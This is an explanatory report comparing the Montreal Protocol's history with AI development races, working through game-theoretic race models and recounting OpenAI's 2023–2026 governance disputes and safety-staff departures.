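In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

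IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* quotes Molina's recollection that he and Rowland decided to tell policy makers and the news media as well as other scientists, because they thought society would not act otherwise. They needed publicity because the danger came from products that millions of people were buying, whereas Szilard had wanted to keep a dangerous result within a few laboratories.

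American consumers reacted before their government did. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other companies followed. Federal agencies then moved to end non-essential aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, and their producers carried on. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because their country acted alone. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosol use, so the American action had reduced emissions for about a decade at most.

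### A small circle of scientists and officials

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals, often from several disciplines, who inform governments about a technical problem and share beliefs about it and about what should be done. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that such a community played a primary role in the ozone case. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both form their policies.

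The group was small. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, includes Molina and Rowland, a few scientists at NASA, Harvard and other institutions, and two US State Department officials, including Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators.

According to *Contrasting approaches* (Benedick, 1999), the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union made two-thirds of the world's CFCs and opposed strong limits. The United States was the only major producer in favour, and seven smaller countries supported it. Most other governments were indifferent, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The Americans set up joint research with the Soviet space agency and quietly sought support from Belgium, Denmark and Germany. They also sent environmental campaigners to Britain to help campaigners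 there prompt awkward questions in Parliament, and the British government formally protested. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, argued for a strong treaty and had the trust of developing countries.

The negotiators had less evidence than people now tend to remember. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica thinned dramatically each spring, but nobody had yet shown that CFCs were responsible. Scientists advised Benedick not to rely on this "ozone hole", because the case for a treaty would collapse if the hole turned out to have another cause. Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole drove the negotiations anyway, because it frightened people in a way that a gradual decline never had. Both accounts could be right, since the hole could put pressure on governments even while the negotiators left it out of their arguments.

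### DuPont changes its position

Fewer than six companies dominated CFC production. The largest was DuPont, which had built Hanford for the Manhattan Project. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but meanwhile it lobbied against regulation. DuPont later said that the theory predicted only gradual ozone depletion, so it had thought there was time to settle the science first.

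By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped paying for this research in the early 1980s, when estimates of future ozone loss had fallen and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence again. They found that growing production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont announced its support for international limits that September.

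DuPont also had commercial reasons to support limits. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, whereas DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals to be able to make them. The substitutes lacked a market, and a worldwide limit on CFCs would create one. DuPont also expected Congress or regulators to act if there was no treaty, and American rules would have restricted it more tightly than its European competitors.

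In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that about three weeks later the company announced it would stop as substitutes became available. Between those dates, an international panel reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. DuPont's executives said that only the science had mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this, because the company had turned towards substitutes in 1986, before the strongest evidence existed. The panel's report probably explains why DuPont went from accepting limits to giving up CFCs within days, but, as with Genentech's artificial insulin gene, restraint was much easier because there was another way to make money.

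### How the treaty made staying out unattractive

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven parties, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it.

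Eleven small countries could have satisfied the first condition without making much difference. The second meant that no country would be bound until most of the market was, so a country that ratified early did not risk repeating the American experience with aerosols. An American negotiator recalled, in an oral history published by ADST, an association of diplomats, that industrialised countries accounted for about 90% of consumption. They could therefore start without waiting for the rest of the world. The treaty took effect on schedule.

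Countries outside the protocol could still undermine it. If members cut production and non-members did not, factories could move to the non-members, a problem economists call leakage. The protocol therefore also limited each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a member could not close its factories and import the same amount instead. It also banned trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them.

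*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) explains how the trade ban changed each government's choice. The ozone layer is a public good, so each country would rather leave the others to protect it. With the ban in place, each country's best choice depends on how many others have already joined.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining costs a small country one unit more than it gains from its own cuts, and that losing access to the entire world market in these goods would cost it six units. The country loses trade with non-members if it joins and with members if it stays out.

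| Share of the world market already inside | Cost of joining | Cost of joining if a fund pays the extra unit | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Half | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-thirds | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The country would always save one unit by staying out if there were no trade ban. With the ban, joining costs less than staying out once about 58% of the market has joined, and the advantage grows as others join. The two-thirds rule served a similar purpose to the minimum viable coalition in race models, which is the smallest group that gains from restraint even if outsiders carry on, although the negotiators did not calculate the threshold that way.

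The threat also had to be credible, but trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them. Members had a selfish reason to carry out this one, because the ban would keep their own industries from losing business to outsiders. Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that they never had to impose it. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough. The ban may have broken international trade rules against discrimination, but Barrett knew of no country that had complained.

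Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover these countries' additional costs. By 2009 rich countries had paid in more than $2.5 billion, according to Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009). He argues that the money made the threat fair, since it would have been hard to justify punishing poor countries for a problem that rich ones had mostly caused. But he thinks payments alone would have achieved little, because somebody would still have had to make the rich countries pay.

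India's experience shows how the incentives worked. India used the extra years to expand its CFC factories, hoping to supply the developing world once richer countries stopped production. But its neighbours were already switching to newer technology and closed their markets, leaving India with capacity it could not use.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable way to deter countries from leaving or missing their targets. Canada had been an early supporter of limits on CFCs, but by 2005 its greenhouse gas emissions were about 30% above its Kyoto target. Barrett attributes part of the difference to the problems themselves, since replacing CFCs cost little compared with the skin cancer it would prevent.

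The 1987 cuts would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer. Expert panels, which included people from the affected industries, regularly reviewed the science and the available technology, and the treaty's members tightened the limits in response. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and by the late 1990s the number of controlled chemicals had risen from eight to more than 90. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) warns against crediting only regulators, because companies' technological choices also determined what was possible. Electronics firms, for example, found cheaper ways to clean circuit boards without waiting for DuPont's substitutes.

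C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that world consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell by more than 98% as a result. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties extended the treaty to them in 2016. Almost all parties have met their first targets for these gases, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and world production of them fell in 2024.

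### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Countries reported that they had ended production by 2010. Scientists expected the gas's concentration in the air to fall faster and faster, even though old foam and equipment would keep leaking it. Instead, the decline slowed from about 2013.

In 2018 scientists announced that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. They had measured the air at remote sites around the world and calculated how much new gas would account for the slower decline. To find the source, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, and other researchers used readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. They combined the readings with models of the wind to trace polluted air back to where it came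 from. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the global monitoring networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The uncertainty ranges for the world totals overlap, but NOAA is more certain of the changes between periods. Emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 7,000, and eastern China accounted for roughly half of the increase. Most of the Chinese emissions came from two provinces, Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has identified where the rest of the increase came from, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations nearby.

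The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. NOAA concluded that the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the new CFC-11 may still be trapped in foam and will leak out slowly.

China acted without other members having to restrict its trade, so the episode tested detection more than punishment. Detection worked, but the public warning came about five years after the rise began.

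### How far the comparison with AI goes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the protocol's success to clear science, available alternatives and help for countries that would bear the costs. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition.

The most important difference between CFCs and AI is probably that CFCs could be replaced. They made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and a refrigerator with a different chemical inside still keeps food cold. A frontier lab that holds back its most capable model has no equally capable but safer one to sell instead. In 1987, though, replacements for CFCs were not ready for most uses. In March 1988 company officials still thought the main ones for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.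 The treaty gave companies a reason to finish them. A rule requiring safer AI might also encourage companies to develop it, but they would have less to go on than DuPont, which already knew which chemicals to try.

Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect and might do more damage. Anyone can sample the air for CFCs. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an air sample would not reveal what a company is training inside one. A five-year delay in noticing would span many generations of AI models. Ozone loss depends on total emissions, so the treaty could achieve most of its purpose even while a few factories cheated. By contrast, a single developer could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement by releasing a dangerous system.

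Both industries have few leading producers, so a few decisions can change a great deal. But DuPont gave up an ageing business with poor margins, while frontier labs would be limiting the fastest-growing part of theirs. A lab might still support strict safety rules if it could meet them more easily than its competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe describe alliances between environmentalists and profit-seeking companies as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". These can be effective, but they also arouse suspicion. When DuPont called for limits in 1986, European producers feared that it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty so it could profit from the breakthrough.

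## What a careful team can achieve in models of a race

The historical cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences mattered. The biologists of 1974 shared a few funders, had no product to sell and faced little real danger, and any of these might explain why everyone complied. A mathematical model leaves out almost everything, but we can change its conditions one at a time, which makes it easier to see what a careful team's influence depends on.

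### The basic model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

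Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to m equally likely. A team can gain at most one unit by skipping precautions, so capability mostly decides the race when m is large, and willingness to take risks decides it when m is small. The last variable is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

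In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/m, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The gain, εse/m, equals the loss, ε/n, when safety, s, is m/(en). If m is at least en, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − m/(en).

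A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Weaker teams therefore take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it. At the highest enmity, e = 1, a team half a unit ahead chooses only half of full safety.

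The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | m | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Lower enmity and a greater weight on capability (m) always reduce the danger. Extra teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and m is large. At m = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

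Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners on safety.

### One careful team against a reckless one

All the teams in that model are equally willing to cut corners. A competent minority might instead insist on full safety whatever its rivals do. The paper does not analyze this case, but its scoring rule is enough to work out the result.

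Suppose two teams have capabilities spread evenly from 0 to m. The careful team gives up one unit of progress for full safety and the reckless team gives up none, so the careful team wins only if its capability is more than one unit higher. If each pair of capabilities is a point in a square with sides of length m, the pairs where the careful team wins fill a triangle with two sides of length m − 1. The careful team's chance of winning is therefore (m − 1)²/(2m²) when m is above 1, and zero otherwise.

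| m | Careful team beats one reckless rival | Careful team beats four reckless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 28% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.5% | 12% |

A reckless winner always causes a disaster in this example, so the careful team's chances of winning are also the chances of avoiding one. Against a single rival, a head start of one unit would give the careful team an even chance again, whatever the value of m. A lab that delays training a model for safety reasons, as Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was doing, gives up some of its lead.

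The careful team might do better by being somewhat less careful. At safety level s, its chance of both winning and avoiding disaster is s(m − s)²/(2m²), which is highest at s = m/3, or at full safety once m reaches 3. At m = 2, two-thirds of full safety gives a 14.8% chance of a good outcome, compared with 12.5% at full safety. The gain is small, and it depends on the team being right about the rival's precautions. If the rival was taking full precautions, the careful team's lower safety level would raise the chance of disaster from zero to about 22%.

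The physicists who raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany overestimated their rival, whose bomb programme hardly existed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses this race as an illustration and notes that overestimating a rival can lead an actor to put too much into capability and too little into safety.

### The smallest group worth joining

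A careful team can also try to hold back together with others. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) asked how many people must restrain themselves to be better off than if nobody did. He called this number, k, the minimum size of a viable coalition.

Suppose each actor who holds back loses 4 points, and each actor's restraint gives everyone, including that actor, 1 point. An actor who holds back alone loses 3 points overall. Four who hold back together break even. Five each receive 5 points and lose 4, so they gain 1 each even if nobody else holds back. The smallest group that gains from restraint, k, is therefore 5.

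The coalition is still fragile. A member who leaves no longer gives up 4 and still receives 4 from the others, so it ends up with 4 instead of 1, while the remaining four gain nothing. A member gains 3 by leaving, whatever the coalition's size, so a penalty of more than 3 would keep members from leaving. The ozone treaty's trade ban was a penalty of this kind.

For some problems the size of the coalition matters less than the number of holdouts. In Schelling's example of whaling, if enough ships hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back cannot benefit from their restraint, however many of them there are. When a single holdout can cause the whole harm, as in a weakest-link task, k equals the total number of actors and only a coalition of everyone is worthwhile. Five labs could form a useful coalition if each one's restraint lowered the danger a little, but not if a sixth could build the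 same dangerous system by itself.

### Where later models disagree

In the basic model with public capabilities, a larger lead always makes the winner safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a lead can also be dangerous because it affects how the team behind behaves. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that is far behind tends to give up. One that is somewhat behind, and hates the idea of losing, may gamble on a version it barely understands, so the risk falls if that state catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind is less capable, catching up raises the risk instead.

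People behaved similarly in a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in a laboratory risk much less than a company or a state, but the result suggests that a careful leader should watch how desperate its nearest rival is.

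The models also differ on the effect of information about capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually less risky than private knowledge, because rivals often discover that they are far apart and compete less. The exception is a race in which a small advantage makes victory much more likely. The basic model is an extreme case of such a race, since the highest score wins however narrow the margin, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

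Information can also help when teams can react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. Each step raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where another step would not be worth the risk even if its rival stood still. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium.

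Fudenberg and Koh then made each firm unsure whether its rival was the kind that never stops. When the firms have little trust in each other, both always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at moderate levels of trust, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

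The two economists' next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), replaces the firms' decision to stop with a choice of speed. This allows for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it.

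Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances half as fast, and getting ahead of it carries a constant yearly risk. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Yearly risk of disaster | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, and cannot sustain pacing |
| 5% to 10% | They may either race or pace |
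| Above 10% | They can pace, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. If safety knowledge advanced at 90% of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so any concern for the rest of the world would make pacing easier.

This result is much better for a careful leader than the example of the two teams, mainly because only the most advanced system is dangerous in this model. A follower can race without harming anybody until it takes the lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard can cause a disaster while still behind, by deploying a system it does not understand. A careful lab's influence therefore depends partly on whether danger comes from how advanced AI is or from how carelessly somebody uses it.

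Secrecy weakens pacing. If a firm agreed to advance at half speed but secretly raced for a year, it would gain a lead equal to half a year of racing before its rival found out. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if firms reveal their internal models soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay before rivals learn of these models.

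They also treat the speed of safety research as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing slows this research at each level of capability. If developers replace AI systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. That would make pacing more valuable than the model implies, if the current generation is good enough to help with that work.

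*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) agrees with the basic model that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In its model, beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects a net loss from reaching AGI. A disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources reduces the risk from AGI when there are few firms and increases it when there are many.

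*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model in which a careful firm can influence its competitors without winning the race. If the firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A promise it could quietly abandon would not have this effect.

### Testing the assumptions

The basic model has one winner. Critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that AI competition has no finish line and that others quickly copy what the leader knows. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and doubts that coming first would give a lasting monopoly.

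If they are right, winning is worth less and teams have less reason to hurry. But a careful winner also protects people less. In the example with m = 4, the careful team comes first 28% of the time. If the reckless team finishes its own system a few months later, the careful team has only postponed the disaster, unless it uses those months to stop its rival or change the rival's methods.

The basic model also assumes that no team benefits from another's safety work. If the careful team instead publishes its methods, and the reckless team gets half of full safety from them without losing any speed, the chance of avoiding disaster at m = 2 rises from 12.5% to 56%. At m = 1, where the careful team can never win, it rises from zero to 50%. Sharing helps far more than winning in this case, as one would expect of a best-shot task.

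*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) reached a similar result with a spreadsheet model. In the model, half of one player's safety work also helps the other, and the opponent puts everything into speed. The careful player still does best by putting everything into safety, even though this reduces its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, an unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent is somewhat more likely to misuse a safe AI.

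Both calculations assume that the rival uses the methods and does not respond by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues found that a rival sometimes would take more risks. A modest safety improvement can lead a state to deploy a powerful version it had previously thought too dangerous, which raises the overall risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help.

A leader could also share some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue another kind of technology, as in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). Such a deal can be self-enforcing, because a side that cheats loses what it receives from the other. When the rewards for winning are high, though, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

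Teams' preferences can also change. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a promise by companies to share extraordinarily large profits, which would make losing the race less bad for a team. With m = 2 and two teams that each know only their own capability, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 33% to 19%.

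### Is it really a race?

Grace argues that people too readily assume they are in an arms race. In her simplest game, two players decide whether to build weapons. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, so each should build whatever the other does. If building would certainly destroy everything, neither should build, even if the other does. Between these extremes, she supposes that any building has a 50% chance of costing both players 10 and otherwise leads to the ordinary arms race. One player's average results are then:

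| | The other does not build | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build | 0 | −10 |
| Builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the other does. With the same stakes, building is always best if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never best if it is above 90%. Between those values, a player's choice depends on what it believes about the other. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a similar middle range, although the two models are otherwise very different.

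A player may need to trust its rival a lot before it can justify holding back. At a 50% chance of disaster, a player should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will. At a 70% chance of disaster, the threshold rises to 71%. Convincing a rival of the danger can therefore do as much to restrain it as convincing it that one doesn't intend to build. Grace points out that her numbers are made up, and the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the expense of building AI.

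She concludes that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race, and that talking to the other side is worth trying. AI Impacts, a research group she helped found, adds that even if many people are building AI very fast, going fast may not be each one's best selfish strategy. In 1939, Joliot-Curie's team believed it was competing with laboratories everywhere, but it really had only one competitor.

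Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, applies this argument to the United States and China. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. One of his co-authors gives some of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. China's main AI plan is about using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as it would need to do for a state project to build AGI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

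Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. That could happen in Grace's middle range, where a player who wrongly expects the other to build should build too, which then gives the other a reason to build.

The evidence about China is less one-sided than that phrase suggests. Transformer also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and that China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop general AI. Whatever China's aims, American companies are also competing with each other. Even a rival that isn't aiming for AGI, and follows closely for ordinary commercial reasons, leaves a careful leader little time to spend on safety before somebody else has a similar system.

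## OpenAI, 2023–2026: a safety-minded minority inside a leading lab

The race models treat each lab as one player that decides how careful to be. In a real lab, directors, managers, researchers and investors disagree about this, and the people who worry most about losing control of AI may be few. They seemed well placed at OpenAI in the summer of 2023, when they held half the board seats and the company had promised their research what sounded like a fifth of its computing power. Within a year they had lost both the seats and the promised computing power.

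### The board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge of both. The directors had a duty to the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity, not to investors. On paper, a handful of directors could overrule every investor, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and had no seat on the board.

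In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology executives Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their statement said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job.

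Microsoft heard the news only moments before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and investors began pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and offered jobs to their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of three. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat.

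The directors kept their legal right to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company by hiring the staff. If the directors had held out, the same people would probably have continued the same research for an employer with no comparable board. The ozone treaty had a trade ban to keep factories from moving out of its reach, but OpenAI's board had no similar way to stop its staff from leaving.

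The employees had reasons to sign that had little to do with safety. A planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, would have let many of them turn their shares into cash if the company survived. Some were loyal to Altman, and some were angry that nobody would explain the decision. No one can say how many would have signed if the board had published its evidence.

Unlike the Manhattan Project in July 1945, OpenAI still needed its researchers every day, so together they had something close to a veto. They used it against the directors most concerned about safety.

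People still dispute whether the board removed Altman over safety. Shear wrote, soon after his appointment, that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

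Toner described the loss of trust differently in a podcast interview that May. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

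These accounts are compatible. The directors may not have objected to any particular product and still have concluded that they could not oversee safety if the chief executive misinformed them. A minority at the top of a company depends on other people to tell it what the company is doing, and this problem came up again in 2026.

### The safety staff leave

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and the company hoped to solve the problem within four years. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over those four years.

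Many people took this to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would have. But the company's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If capacity triples every year, a yearly amount fixed at 20% of the first year's capacity is only 0.7% of the fourth year's capacity, and adds up to 2% of the four-year total.

The team had trouble getting even the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. It later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement said that many teams would contribute, but it described the purpose as aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. OpenAI had published no schedule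 for providing the computing power and no accounts of its use, so before 2027 the team had little basis for showing that the company had broken its promise.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024, told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by that August. He thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". For him the board crisis had "sealed the deal", because the three directors most focused on AGI safety lost their seats. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, as the communications and lobbying departments gained more say over what could be published.

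The count comes from one critic of the company. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and it still employed other people to make its existing products safe. But many of the departures were public, including that of John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

Leaving in protest could be expensive. Until May 2024, departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

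Several of those who left continued similar work elsewhere. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company. For a best-shot task such as finding an alignment method, it matters little which lab employs the person who finds it, and some of these researchers may have done better work after they moved. But restraint is a weakest-link task, and OpenAI now had fewer people who would argue for it.

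The departures also weakened a plan for involving the rest of society. Kokotajlo said the idea in 2022 was for companies to study the long-term risks and promise how they would respond if their systems became dangerous. Legislators could then use those promises as a template for laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful models, and Kokotajlo called this a betrayal of the plan. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but safety staff who had counted on turning OpenAI's promises into law found that its lobbyists could work against that goal.

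### What the 2025 restructuring kept

After dissolving the superalignment team, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in August 2024 and became the committee's chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated mission as well as shareholders' profits. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed the change in return for a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety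 and security of each model.

That committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can stop the release of a model. Kolter does not sit on the corporation's board, but he can observe its meetings. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission.

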